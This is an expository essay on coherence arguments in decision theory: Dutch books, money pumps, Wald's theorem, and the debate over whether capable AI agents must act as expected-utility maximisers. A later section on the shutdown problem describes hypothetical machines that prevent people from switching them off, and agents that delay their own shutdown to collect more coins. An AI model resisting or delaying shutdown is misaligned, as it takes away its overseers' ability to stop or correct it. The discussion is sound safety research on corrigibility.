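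The proof takes the rules one at a time. For the addition rule, suppose two events can't both happen, and the agent's prices for them add up to more than its price for "one or the other". The bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on each event and buys a ticket on "one or the other" from the agent. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel, and the bookmaker keeps the difference in price. If the two prices add up to less, the bookmaker reverses the trades.

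Conversely, if the agent's degrees of belief obey the rules, no finite set of tickets at those prices guarantees a loss. Each ticket's expected payout then equals its price, so every combination of bets has an expected gain of zero, whereas a combination that lost money in every case would have an expected gain below zero. A designer needs this converse as much as the theorem, because if bookmakers could also guarantee a profit against coherent agents, avoiding sure loss would be no reason to build one. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) treats the two results together as the mathematical premise of every argument of this type.

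The method extends to conditional probability. The probability of rain and a late train should equal the probability of rain times the probability of a late train if it rains. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives prices that break this rule. In terms of trains, the agent charges 60p for a ticket on rain, 70p for a ticket on a late train if it rains (with a refund if it stays dry), and 20p for a ticket on both, where the rule requires 42p. The bookmaker sells the agent the two dear tickets and buys the cheap one from it. The bookmaker's profit is:

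- dry: 60p − 20p = 40p
- rain, train on time: 60p + 70p − 20p − £1 = 10p
- rain, train late: 60p + 70p − 20p − £1 − £1 + £1 = 10p

An agent can also lose money through the way it changes its mind. The philosopher David Lewis showed that a bookmaker can profit for certain if an agent's price for a bet today differs from the average price it expects to set after learning more. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates how large this sure loss can be. Let D be the largest gap, over all events, between a system's present forecast and the average of its forecasts after the next observation. If the system can never owe more than it has, a bookmaker can be sure of taking at most D/(1+D) of its wealth. For example, if it now puts rain on Sunday at 50 per cent but its Saturday forecasts will average 60 per cent, D is 0.1 and the sure loss is at most about 9 per cent. The result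 concerns only whether the forecasts agree with each other, not whether either is accurate.

All of this assumes that the agent buys and sells at the same price, which few traders do. Suppose the forecaster buys tickets only at 50p or less and sells them only at 70p or more. If she buys both tickets, she pays at most £1 and gets £1 back. If she sells both, she collects at least £1.40 and pays out £1. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her, though her degrees of belief add up to 120 per cent. In general, an agent is safe if some set of proper probabilities fits between its buying and selling prices, even if its own degrees of belief are different.

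She could also trade at a single price and decline the second ticket. Once she has paid 60p for the rain ticket, buying the other would guarantee a 20p loss. The theorem assumes that bets which are acceptable one at a time are acceptable together, but an agent that considers all its bets together may refuse one it would accept alone. But then her 60 per cent no longer determines what she will pay, and the threat of sure loss gives her no reason to correct it.

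Yudkowsky grants that trading at a single price is unwise, since better-informed customers will pick the side that suits them, so he offers a version of the argument without a bookmaker. Suppose an agent gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7. It can swap an apple for 0.8 of an apple if a coin lands heads and 0.8 of an apple if it lands tails. It values the swap at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it trades a whole apple for a certain 0.8 of one. A builder could add a check that 0.8 either way is simply 0.8, but the check would have to recognise every way of dividing a certainty into cases. If the weights add up to one, no such check is needed. This is a good engineering argument for such weights, provided that the agent already decides by weighting outcomes.

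### Money pumps

The corresponding argument for transitivity uses trades instead of bets. Yudkowsky's example is someone who prefers pineapple to mushroom on a pizza, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. Suppose this person has a mushroom slice and £1, and will pay a penny for any swap to a slice they prefer:

| Trade | Slice afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mushroom | £1.00 |
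| Mushroom and 1p for pineapple | Pineapple | 99p |
| Pineapple and 1p for onion | Onion | 98p |
| Onion and 1p for mushroom | Mushroom | 97p |

After 33 rounds the agent has the slice it started with and a single penny. An agent like this can also incur losses without anyone cheating it. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), describes an agent that would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley, so it will keep driving from one city to the next until it runs out of petrol.

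An agent that looks ahead can avoid a sure loss to the pizza seller. Suppose it knows that all three offers are coming and that the dealing ends as soon as it refuses one. It can work out that if it had the onion slice, it would swap it for the mushroom. Accepting the onion would therefore leave it with mushroom, and it prefers the pineapple. So it stops after one swap and keeps the pineapple, which it likes better than its original slice and thinks worth the penny.

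But a cleverer seller can exploit an agent that looks ahead. Suppose the agent has the onion slice, and the seller announces three offers, to be made in this order until the agent accepts one:

1. Pay 1p, keep the onion slice and hear no more offers.
2. Swap the onion slice for pineapple.
3. Swap the onion slice for mushroom.

The agent reasons backwards. It would accept the last offer, because it prefers mushroom to onion. So when it is offered the pineapple, it will really be choosing between pineapple and mushroom, and it will take the pineapple. Its choice now is therefore between onion less a penny and pineapple. It prefers the onion by more than a penny, so it pays. It could have kept the onion slice for nothing by refusing every offer.

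The agent could still avoid the loss by resolving at the start to refuse every offer, then turning down the mushroom at the end even though it would rather have it. So an agent can avoid sure losses without having transitive preferences, but only if it stops acting on at least one of its circular preferences whenever acting on all of them would guarantee a loss. Building in three preferences and a mechanism for overriding one of them takes more work than leaving one out, and it is hard to see what the extra work would achieve.

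Inconsistent trade-offs waste resources even when nobody is trading with the agent. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant that would save one child costs $1,000,000, and a dialysis machine that would save three people costs $100,000. Buying the transplant and turning down the machine would be a mistake, since the same money could save more lives. If no reallocation of the budget would save more lives, the administrator's choices fit a single price per life, leaving aside options too large for the budget, even if the administrator has never thought of such a price. This example suits the design argument better than the pizza example because the specification provides the aim, and the waste is a failure to achieve it.

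### Wald's theorem

These examples deal with one kind of incoherence at a time. Yudkowsky thinks the real argument for expected utility is a more general result, the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that doesn't know which of several possible states the world is in. Each act has a numerical loss in each state. The agent may observe some data before acting, and it knows how probable the data would be in each state. A strategy specifies what to do after each possible observation, which may include choosing at random. One strategy beats another if its average loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one.

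In the simplest case, there are finitely many states, and the set of average losses the agent can achieve is bounded and includes its boundary. By the theorem, every unbeaten strategy then minimises expected loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states. Conversely, a strategy is unbeaten if it minimises expected loss for probabilities that are all above zero. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, and some unbeaten strategies are only limits of strategies that minimise expected loss.

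A small example without data shows how it works. Someone going out may take an umbrella, a hat or nothing, with these losses:

| Strategy | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 1 | 1 |
| Hat | 3 | 0.8 |
| Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between umbrella and nothing | 3 on average | 0.5 on average |

The umbrella is best if the probability of rain is above 20 per cent, and taking nothing is best if it is below. The hat is not best at any probability, so the theorem implies that some option beats it. The coin toss beats it by doing equally well in the rain and better in the dry.

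The proof is easiest to see as a picture in which each strategy is a point, with its average loss in the rain on one axis and in the dry on the other. Choosing between strategies by tossing coins of varying bias fills in the space between the points. The unbeaten strategies lie along the lower left edge of this shape. One can draw a straight line through any point on that edge with no strategy below the line, and the line's slope gives the probabilities of rain and dry weather for which the strategy at that point is best.

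Wald's theorem derives the probabilities in expected utility theory but assumes the rest. Since every outcome has a numerical loss, the agent's preferences among outcomes are complete and transitive from the start. More importantly, the definition of "beats" uses average losses. In the rain the coin toss has an average loss of 3, but half the time the loss is 5. Someone who dreads getting soaked may prefer the hat, whose loss is never more than 3, and the theorem gives no reason to call this a mistake. The hat counts as beaten only because the theorem measures any gamble with known chances by its average loss.

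Here too, an agent can act like a maximiser without being one. A person who always takes an umbrella because that minimises their worst possible loss acts just like a maximiser who thinks rain is fairly likely.

### From sure loss to a prediction about machines

Omohundro turned these results into a forecast. He thought it hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history would obey a list of axioms. It seemed to him much stronger to argue that the system would pay a price for breaking them. He called anything that uses up an agent's resources for no benefit, by its own lights, a vulnerability. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the paper behind his talk, concludes that systems which improve themselves converge on the design that von Neumann's work describes. With Yudkowsky's version, the argument runs:

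1. An agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility is open to losing something it values for no gain.
2. Such losses make an agent less capable.
3. Whoever shapes an artificial agent, including the agent itself if it can rewrite its own program, will remove what makes it less capable.
4. Sufficiently capable artificial agents will therefore act as if they maximised expected utility.

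Both men qualify the conclusion. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro says that a system will want to remove its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence is usually too hard to compute. He concludes only that if people cannot see a powerful machine going in circles, it will look to them roughly like an expected-utility maximiser, even if it has faults too subtle for them to find. In a recent restatement, *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) writes that competition may select for agents that behave like maximisers, but counts the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback.

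In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales (2023) concludes that the argument fails, although weaker versions may survive. He objects to the first premise because nobody has found a way to guarantee a loss for agents that violate continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some terrible outcome, a 1 per cent chance, a 0.01 per cent chance, and so on without end. Each penny buys the agent a lower risk, so it has no sure loss, though its choices may look foolish. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes the premise for completeness as well.

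An agent that violates continuity can still follow a theory similar to expected utility. Bales points out that mathematicians have models of agents that satisfy all the axioms except continuity. Such an agent may rank outcomes in dictionary order, like the low-memory alternative to Pollock's stored numbers. A designer who wanted ordinary expected utility would have to include continuity in the specification.

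### Who would offer the trades

Bales makes a further argument against the idea that capable agents will become immune to exploitation. Immunity is useful only if someone or something would otherwise exploit the agent. To do this deliberately, a trader must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to offer. For example, an agent with circular preferences about three rare minerals is unlikely to be exploited by people who own none of them.

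Immunity to sure loss also leaves the agent open to the most common kinds of exploitation. Most people who take advantage of others lie to them, threaten them or know more about the stock market, and a perfectly coherent agent can lose all its money in these ways. A builder with limited time might do better to teach the agent about fraud than to remove the last cycle from its preferences.

Coherence also has disadvantages. It takes computing power, because the agent has to check its beliefs and preferences against one another. And an agent that designs its own successor may not want the successor to be coherent. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A coherent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, which the first agent considers a change for the worse.

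Bales also observes that some successful institutions are incoherent. Suppose a company has three directors who vote on options X, Y and Z. Alice ranks them X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, by two votes to one each time. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote. Perhaps majority voting survives because a board can refuse to reopen a question once it has settled it. Like the pizza eater's resolution, such a rule stops the board from cycling through the options without giving it a consistent ranking. Bales admits that the example is weak evidence about machines, but it shows that competition can leave a known fault in place for a very long time.

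His case is weaker where no trader is involved. An agent that refuses every bet a stranger offers still has to make other choices. In Omohundro's example, a driver chooses between two motorways without knowing the traffic on either. Either choice is in effect a bet, and a driver with inconsistent expectations may waste time without anyone having planned it. The agent that drives in circles round San Francisco Bay wastes time in the same way. Such losses give an agent good reason to be coherent about the choices it meets often. Protection against every possible sequence of offers is useful only against a determined opponent. Bales similarly concludes that exploitation pushes capable agents towards expected utility, most strongly in common situations and in those where someone might really exploit them.

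### Whether every agent maximises something

The computer scientist Rohin Shah objects that even if capable agents do act as if they maximised expected utility, this rules out no behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Take a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. Let a utility function assign 1 to the complete history in which the creature makes exactly the twitches it makes, and 0 to every other history. The creature maximises this function perfectly.

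The same device excuses the victim of a money pump. In an example from Bales, an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Perhaps the agent wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, and thought each worth a penny, in which case its preferences are not circular. Similarly, people who fly to Paris and home again end up where they started with less money, but we don't think they have been tricked.

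If utilities can attach to whole histories without restriction, every design, even a useless one, acts as if it maximised expected utility. Every agent would then have to satisfy the norm, but only because the norm rules out no behaviour. Bales argues that to say anything about what an agent will do, one must first limit what its utility function can be about, and this takes independent knowledge of the agent.

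This is a serious problem for Omohundro's forecast, which is supposed to cover machines whose goals nobody knows yet. It is less serious for a builder, because the specification fixes the aim. A builder who wants a machine that saves lives or makes money can't excuse a wasteful one by saying that it might have valued the waste, so going in circles is again a fault relative to that aim. But the resulting norm depends on the aim, since an agent built to take scenic drives round the Bay should drive in circles.

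*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) defends the forecast against Shah. Grace agrees that coherence does not rule out any behaviour, but thinks it can still make some behaviour more likely. She argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent preferences that fit its behaviour. Her example is a software assistant that manages someone's gym membership. It signs up at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than it could have had for $5. An observer could suppose that it likes agreeing to things. But if it actually wants a good membership and a low price, and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. The assistant, its makers and its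 owner then all have a reason to change it.

Grace expects that such changes would usually be small. An agent that sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue ones and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start caring about one exact sequence of trades. It would also waste less, which would make it better at pursuing the goals it already had. This is her guess, and she says nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and they still choose inconsistently in Allais's lotteries.

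Grace's reply depends on the agent having preferences that are separate from its behaviour. An agent like Pollock's plausibly has them, since it stores its likings and calculates from them. It is less clear that a machine that only links situations to actions does, and Grace accepts that the arguments may not apply to an agent without preferences.

### When a fault is worth removing

An agent may not adopt a better strategy even if one exists. A second piece by Grace, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists what must be true before the risk of loss leads an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may involve many preferences at once, and to change its own preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to bother with, and the agent must regard it as a reason to change them. This last condition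 may not hold, because the pizza eater thought every swap was an improvement and might conclude that three improvements were well worth threepence.

Evolution meets these conditions only for faults that matter often. Omohundro once had a car with a shiny bumper, and a male bird mistook its reflection for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. A bird that ignored bumpers would have done better, but birds had not encountered enough bumpers for evolution to remove the habit. Omohundro expects self-improving machines to be different because they can look for faults before anything has exposed them. They still have to find the faults, and searching takes resources.

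Makers may also remove coherent preferences from an agent. Grace imagines a machine that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays. It loses nothing by its own standards. But if its owner thinks $13 is too much for a red ball on any day, and the machine buys one for $15 on a Tuesday, the owner will want to alter it. What the makers remove depends on their preferences as well as the machine's.

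The design argument requires only that a faulty design be worse than one without the fault, not that anyone actually remove the fault. Whether the faulty design is worse depends partly on the cost of the repair. Suppose that repairing a fault takes £10 of computing time, and that the fault would cost the agent £100 if anybody exploited it. The repaired agent then finishes £90 ahead of the faulty one if somebody exploits the fault, and £10 behind if nobody does. If the specification includes both environments, neither design is better in both, so the repair is not forced. A repair that costs almost nothing, such as dropping one of three circular preferences about pizza, is much easier to defend. The theorems compare only what agents win and lose in bets and trades, and leave out the cost of building and running the agents, so they treat every repair as free.

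## Whether completeness and independence are forced

It is doubtful that violating completeness or independence is a fault that needs repair. An agent that violates either axiom can avoid every sure loss if it considers the options it has already turned down or the plans it has already made. Defenders of the axioms reply that it is irrational to let the past guide a choice in this way.

### Gaps in preference

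Suppose Maya has offers of a teaching post and a place in an orchestra, and prefers neither to the other. If she is indifferent, an extra £500 a year would make her prefer teaching. But the jobs may be so different that she would still have no preference between them if teaching paid £500 more, even though she would rather teach for more money than for less. In that case she has a gap in her preferences, which completeness forbids.

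A is the teaching post, A− is the same post at £500 a year less, and B is the orchestra. No utility function fits Maya's preferences, because B would need the same utility as both A and A−, but A must have a higher utility than A−.

Limited memory doesn't justify incomplete preferences, since an agent can work out its preferences when it needs them. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, counts an agent's preferences as complete in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) if it would rank any two options on comparing them. So someone's preferences can be complete even if they haven't yet compared two particular jobs. Maya's are incomplete because she has compared the jobs and still can't rank them.

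### A loss and a policy that prevents it

Maya holds offer A. She may swap it for B, and later swap B for A−. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she ends up with the post she started with at £500 a year less.

Her preferences don't require her to make either swap, and she might stop at the orchestra, so a swindler could not rely on this scheme. Still, a designer would not want an agent that might lose £500 for nothing.

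As a remedy, Thornley proposes never taking an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Once Maya has given up A, she refuses A− and keeps B. He shows that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own choices. Because Maya looks ahead, she passes up A only if something still to come is no worse than A. The policy could then force her to act against her preferences only by ruling out some option X and leaving her with things she likes less than X. But it rules out X only if X is worse than A, and by transitivity anything worse than X is also worse than A. Everything still to come would therefore be worse than A, which contradicts the assumption that something to come is no worse than A.

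This is why Thornley denies that there are any coherence theorems. People who write about AI often cite theorems to the effect that an agent must act like an expected-utility maximiser or risk choosing a dominated strategy, one that is worse by the agent's own lights than another available strategy. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's do not mention dominated strategies, the Dutch book theorem puts no limits on preferences, and Wald's theorem assumes completeness. Money-pump arguments do concern dominated strategies, but they rest on premises that one can reasonably reject.

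One can still prove the weaker claim that, in any single series of known offers, an agent that follows Thornley's policy acts as if it had picked one of several utility functions at the start and kept to it. An onlooker who saw only one series could not tell the agent from a maximiser. The difference would appear over separate occasions, since Maya might choose the orchestra over A one year and A− over the orchestra a few years later.

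### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

Gustafsson has a more elaborate scheme that is meant to leave Maya no way out. Let B− be the orchestra at £500 a year less, and A−− the teaching post at £1,000 less. She holds A and receives these offers in order until she accepts one:

1. Take A− and hear no more offers.
2. Take A−−.
3. Take B.
4. Keep A or take B−.

Maya reasons backwards. At the last step she has no preference between A and B−, so she might take either. If she refuses B at step 3, she may end up with B−, which is worse than B, or with A, which she does not prefer to B. So she would take B. At step 2 she is therefore choosing between A−− and B, and again might take either. If she refuses A− at step 1, she may end up with A−−, which is worse than A−, or with B, which she does not prefer to A−. So she takes A−, although she could have kept A by refusing every offer.

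The argument assumes that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still open, an assumption Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Without it, there is no reason to think that Maya might take B− at the end. Under Thornley's policy she would not, because she would already have turned down B, so she can safely refuse every offer and keep A. The essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* points out that Gustafsson's whole chain of arguments relies on Decision-Tree Separability.

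Gustafsson defends it by comparing lost options to money already spent. When Maya chooses between A and B−, B is no longer on offer, and having once had that offer gives her no reason to avoid B−. He grants that his pump would fail against someone who follows the rule of keeping to a plan unless they prefer to depart from it. But he does not see what would be irrational about departing from the plan when one has no preference either way.

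He may be right that Maya would not be irrational to take B−. But the design argument does not depend on this, because it concerns whether an agent with gaps must do worse than one without them. A builder who installs Thornley's policy needs the agent to follow it, but need not show that departing from it is irrational. Since the policy also never requires the agent to act against a preference, a builder need not make the agent's preferences complete to protect it from sure loss.

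This also weakens the case for other axioms. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and continuity use completeness as a premise, although his argument against circular preferences does not.

### How well the policy works

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops the idea into a rule for choosing whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans it would find acceptable from there and picks one that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that if an agent with incomplete preferences follows this rule, it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. Its preferences need not be fully transitive, as long as no cycle among them contains a strict preference.

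Critics worry that such an agent will gradually fill its gaps. After swapping A for B, Maya refuses A− just as she would if she preferred the orchestra. After enough such choices, she might act as if her preferences were complete. Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the hay. Petersen proves that an agent that did not foresee the later offers fills no gaps unless new options appear. If they do, how much it fills has a permanent limit that depends on how many options are incomparable with one another.

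One could object that the agent still fills the gaps in its preferences, but all at once, when it picks its plan. This is largely true of an agent that plans its whole life in advance. It matters to a designer who wants the gaps to last, but not to someone who only wants to avoid losses.

### An agent as a committee

An agent with gaps resembles a committee in which every member has a veto. The AI researcher John Wentworth once used this comparison to argue that an agent could have gaps without wasting anything. He later changed his mind, and Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that such a committee has a reason to fill its gaps. In their example, two friends called John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities are:

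| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

John and David can do better by making a contract. Suppose that on 30 evenings they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on 60 evenings they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. John agrees to stop vetoing the switch to anchovy, and David agrees to let a coin toss decide whether he vetoes the switch to pepperoni. On average, they still eat anchovy on 60 evenings, but pepperoni replaces mushroom on the other 30. John's total utility rises from 120 to 150 and David's from 210 to 240. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps of this kind are unstable, because an agent can gain by committing itself to more complete preferences. On their view,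 the only stable agents are those that maximise a utility function.

Thornley objects that the friends lose out because they are short-sighted. If they know that someone will offer pepperoni after the anchovy, they can make both swaps without a contract. He suggests that such an agent should never make a series of trades if another available series is at least as good for every member and better for one. And if the agent can't see what it is missing, it has no reason to change. Wentworth answers that an agent may think about the future without knowing which offers will come. Thornley replies that this agent can treat each choice as a lottery over what may follow and apply the same rule.

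His reply succeeds for an agent that can do these calculations. But a builder may want to save computation by using an agent that considers one offer at a time, and then the builder has to look ahead instead. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted builder might fill the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences. This helps only if the builder knows something about the offers to come. Suppose that in half of cases an agent that picks B will later be able to swap it for A+, an improved A, and in the other half an agent that picks A will be able to swap it for B+. If the agent picks A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is. If the A+ cases made up 60 per cent, always picking B would reduce this to 40 per cent. Completeness is therefore a sensible way to save computation in simple agents in familiar surroundings, but not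 every design needs it.

### Incompleteness on purpose

Some designers want gaps in a machine's preferences so that it will let people switch it off. A machine that prefers the results of staying on has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the switch, and one that prefers the results of being off has a reason to press the switch itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a theorem of Thornley's to this effect. Making the machine indifferent helps little, because any small advantage on one side would create a preference. A gap is less sensitive to small advantages, just as £500 does not settle Maya's choice. Thornley therefore proposes machines that have no preference between histories of different lengths but still prefer better histories to worse ones of the same length.

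Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried this in 2026 with agents that collect coins on a small grid and can press a button to delay the end of the game. The training rewarded agents for varying the game's length at random and for collecting as many coins as they could in whatever time they had. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that this lowers the agent's performance too much. Suppose a game lasts two moves and yields one coin, but if the agent presses the button, it lasts five moves and yields two coins. An ordinary agent always presses it and gets two coins. The agent with the gap presses it half the time and averages one and a half. If the longer game yielded 100 coins, it would still press the button only half the time and average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not count this loss, because it compares the agent's result only with the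 best possible result for a game of the same length. Thorstad compares the agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

The loss in the example is real, but whether it is a fault depends on the specification. The ordinary agent is better if the aim is only to collect coins, but it fails if it must also not interfere with its own shutdown, because it delays shutdown whenever doing so gets it more coins.

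*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) meets that specification by dropping continuity instead of leaving gaps in the agent's preferences. Its design ranks outcomes in dictionary order, with an instruction to shut down ahead of every other task, however valuable.

They also want machines to allow for gaps in preferences because people have such gaps. Developers often train AI systems on people's choices between pairs of answers. If someone has to choose between two answers that she can't compare, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A machine built to assume that her preferences are complete will treat the switch as a mistake. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and question whether maximising preference satisfaction is a good account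 of human rationality.

### The Allais choices over time

An agent may have complete preferences and still violate independence, as Allais's choices do. With the sums that Gustafsson uses, the lotteries are:

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Q | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| R | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| S | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

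People typically choose P over Q and S over R. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0, of winning $1 million be a, and of winning $5 million be b. An expected-utility maximiser prefers P to Q only if a > 0.10b + 0.89a, which simplifies to 0.11a > 0.10b. It prefers S to R only if 0.10b > 0.11a, so it cannot have both preferences.

Gustafsson shows how to make an agent with both preferences pay for nothing. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that gives it R if a coin lands heads and Q if it lands tails. After the toss, a seller will offer to swap R for S, or Q for P, for $2. But before the toss, the agent can pay the seller $1 not to make the offer.

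The agent knows that after the toss it will want to swap, however the coin lands. So if the seller stays, the agent will pay $2 and end up with S on heads or P on tails. But this gives it the same chances as its original ticket: a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. It would rather pay $1 than $2 for the same chances, so it pays the $1. It could have kept its ticket without paying by refusing every offer.

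How much the agent loses depends on how it plans. A naive agent intends to refuse every offer, changes its mind after the toss and pays $2. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and takes them as given, so it pays $1, but it would lose as much as the naive agent if the seller did not offer to leave early. A resolute agent decides at the start to refuse every offer, sticks to this and pays nothing. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice.

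### Whether an agent can be resolute

Suppose the coin lands heads. The resolute agent now holds R and can pay $2 to swap it for S, which it would normally do. Gustafsson argues that there is no good explanation of why it refuses.

If the agent keeps to its plan while still preferring to swap, it is acting against its own preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational because a preference should already reflect everything the agent cares about. If the agent has changed its preference to fit the plan, it has given up one of the preferences that caused the trouble, and the defender of independence has won the argument. If it has made itself unable to swap, it must have started with an option that the original problem did not include, such as handing its wallet to a friend. The agent might also care about keeping to its plan, but he thinks it irrational to care about a past decision for its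 own sake.

An example from the economist Mark Machina suggests otherwise. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just give it to one of them. This violates independence, which implies that a toss between two equally good results is no better than either. When the coin lands heads, she gives the treat to Abigail and sees no reason to toss again. Her choice depends on what might have happened, and it seems sensible. Gustafsson replies that getting a treat fairly is a different outcome from getting it unfairly, so she need not violate independence. His reply is convincing for fairness, but it is harder to find a comparable difference between two payments of $1 million.

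His objections to resoluteness have less force against a designer, who works before the first offer arrives and can build in a disposition to carry out plans without asking the agent to hand over its wallet. The agent can also keep its preferences between whole lotteries. It still takes P when offered only P or Q, and S when offered only S or R. The only swaps it refuses to pay for are those that leave its overall chances unchanged.

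Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, traces the dispute to an ambiguity about what counts as doing badly. If the standard is the agent's preferences among the things it chooses between, each swap is an improvement and the sure loss is no mistake. If the standard is its more basic desires, such as having more money, the loss is a mistake, but the agent may depart from its preferences when following them would lose it money. Thoma concludes that the sure-loss argument supports independence only for agents that want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations.

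### Risk-weighted utility

Buchak has developed a theory for people who make Allais's choices. One can calculate expected utility in steps, by starting with the utility of the worst prize and adding each improvement, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. Buchak's theory does the same, but first adjusts each chance with a function r that represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², the agent gives little weight to improvements that it has only a small chance of getting. Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. Then:

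- P: 1
- Q: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- R: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- S: 0.10² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.02

The agent prefers P to Q and S to R. Its preferences are complete and transitive, so it drops little of the standard theory apart from independence. But it has no special protection against the seller. It values lotteries with the same chances of the same prizes equally, so it pays the $1 if it is sophisticated, though not if it is resolute.

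The agent's choices also depend on how many decisions it considers together. Suppose its utilities equal sums of money, and it can bet on a coin, winning £28 on heads and losing £10 on tails. The bet gains £9 on average, but the agent values it at −10 + 0.5² × 38 = −0.5, so it declines. Two such bets lose £20 with probability 1/4, gain £18 with probability 1/2 and gain £56 with probability 1/4. The agent values the pair at −20 + 0.75² × 38 + 0.25² × 38 = 3.75, so it accepts. If it considers each bet separately, it will turn down both, even though it prefers taking both to taking neither.

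A designer could avoid this by having the agent evaluate its whole future at once. The average result of many small, independent bets is nearly certain, so the agent will choose almost as an expected-utility maximiser would when it faces them. It will still choose differently when its whole future depends on one large gamble.

### Why a designer might still install independence

A designer who can install a resolute policy doesn't need independence to prevent sure losses, but may still want it because it can save memory. Suppose there is an 11 per cent chance that the agent will get to choose between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Otherwise it gets a fixed prize. If the fixed prize is $1 million, planning to take the certain million amounts to choosing P over Q. If the fixed prize is nothing, planning to take the gamble amounts to choosing S over R. So when a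 resolute agent with Allais's preferences gets to choose, it must know which fixed prize it missed, or at least what it planned to do. An agent that satisfies independence doesn't need to remember either, because what it missed doesn't affect what it should do next.

Independence lets an agent ignore the many outcomes it misses over a long life. It then has less to store, and it can hand a decision to a simpler routine without passing on how the decision arose. Completeness also saves memory, since Thornley's policy for agents with incomplete preferences requires them to remember the options they have turned down. These savings give many builders a good reason to install both axioms, but its strength depends on how scarce memory is and what else the builder wants. An agent could also save memory by storing only its plan, as long as events don't force it to make a new one.

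Independence also makes an agent easier to test. If its choice between two options never depends on what could have happened earlier but didn't, an engineer can learn how it will choose by offering it the options once. With a resolute agent that has Allais's preferences, the engineer would have to repeat the test for each history that might lead to the choice.

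## What capable agents have been proved to contain

The arguments about sure loss start from a fault in an agent's preferences and derive the loss that results. Other proofs start from the assumption that an agent does well at a range of tasks and derive what it must contain to do so. Wentworth calls these selection theorems, and in 2021 he proposed a research programme to find more of them. If good performance requires a certain structure, then any process that favours good performers, such as evolution, the training of a neural network or competition between firms, will also favour that structure. These theorems suit the design argument because a specification is a statement about performance, and a builder can adopt one without first accepting any axiom about preferences.

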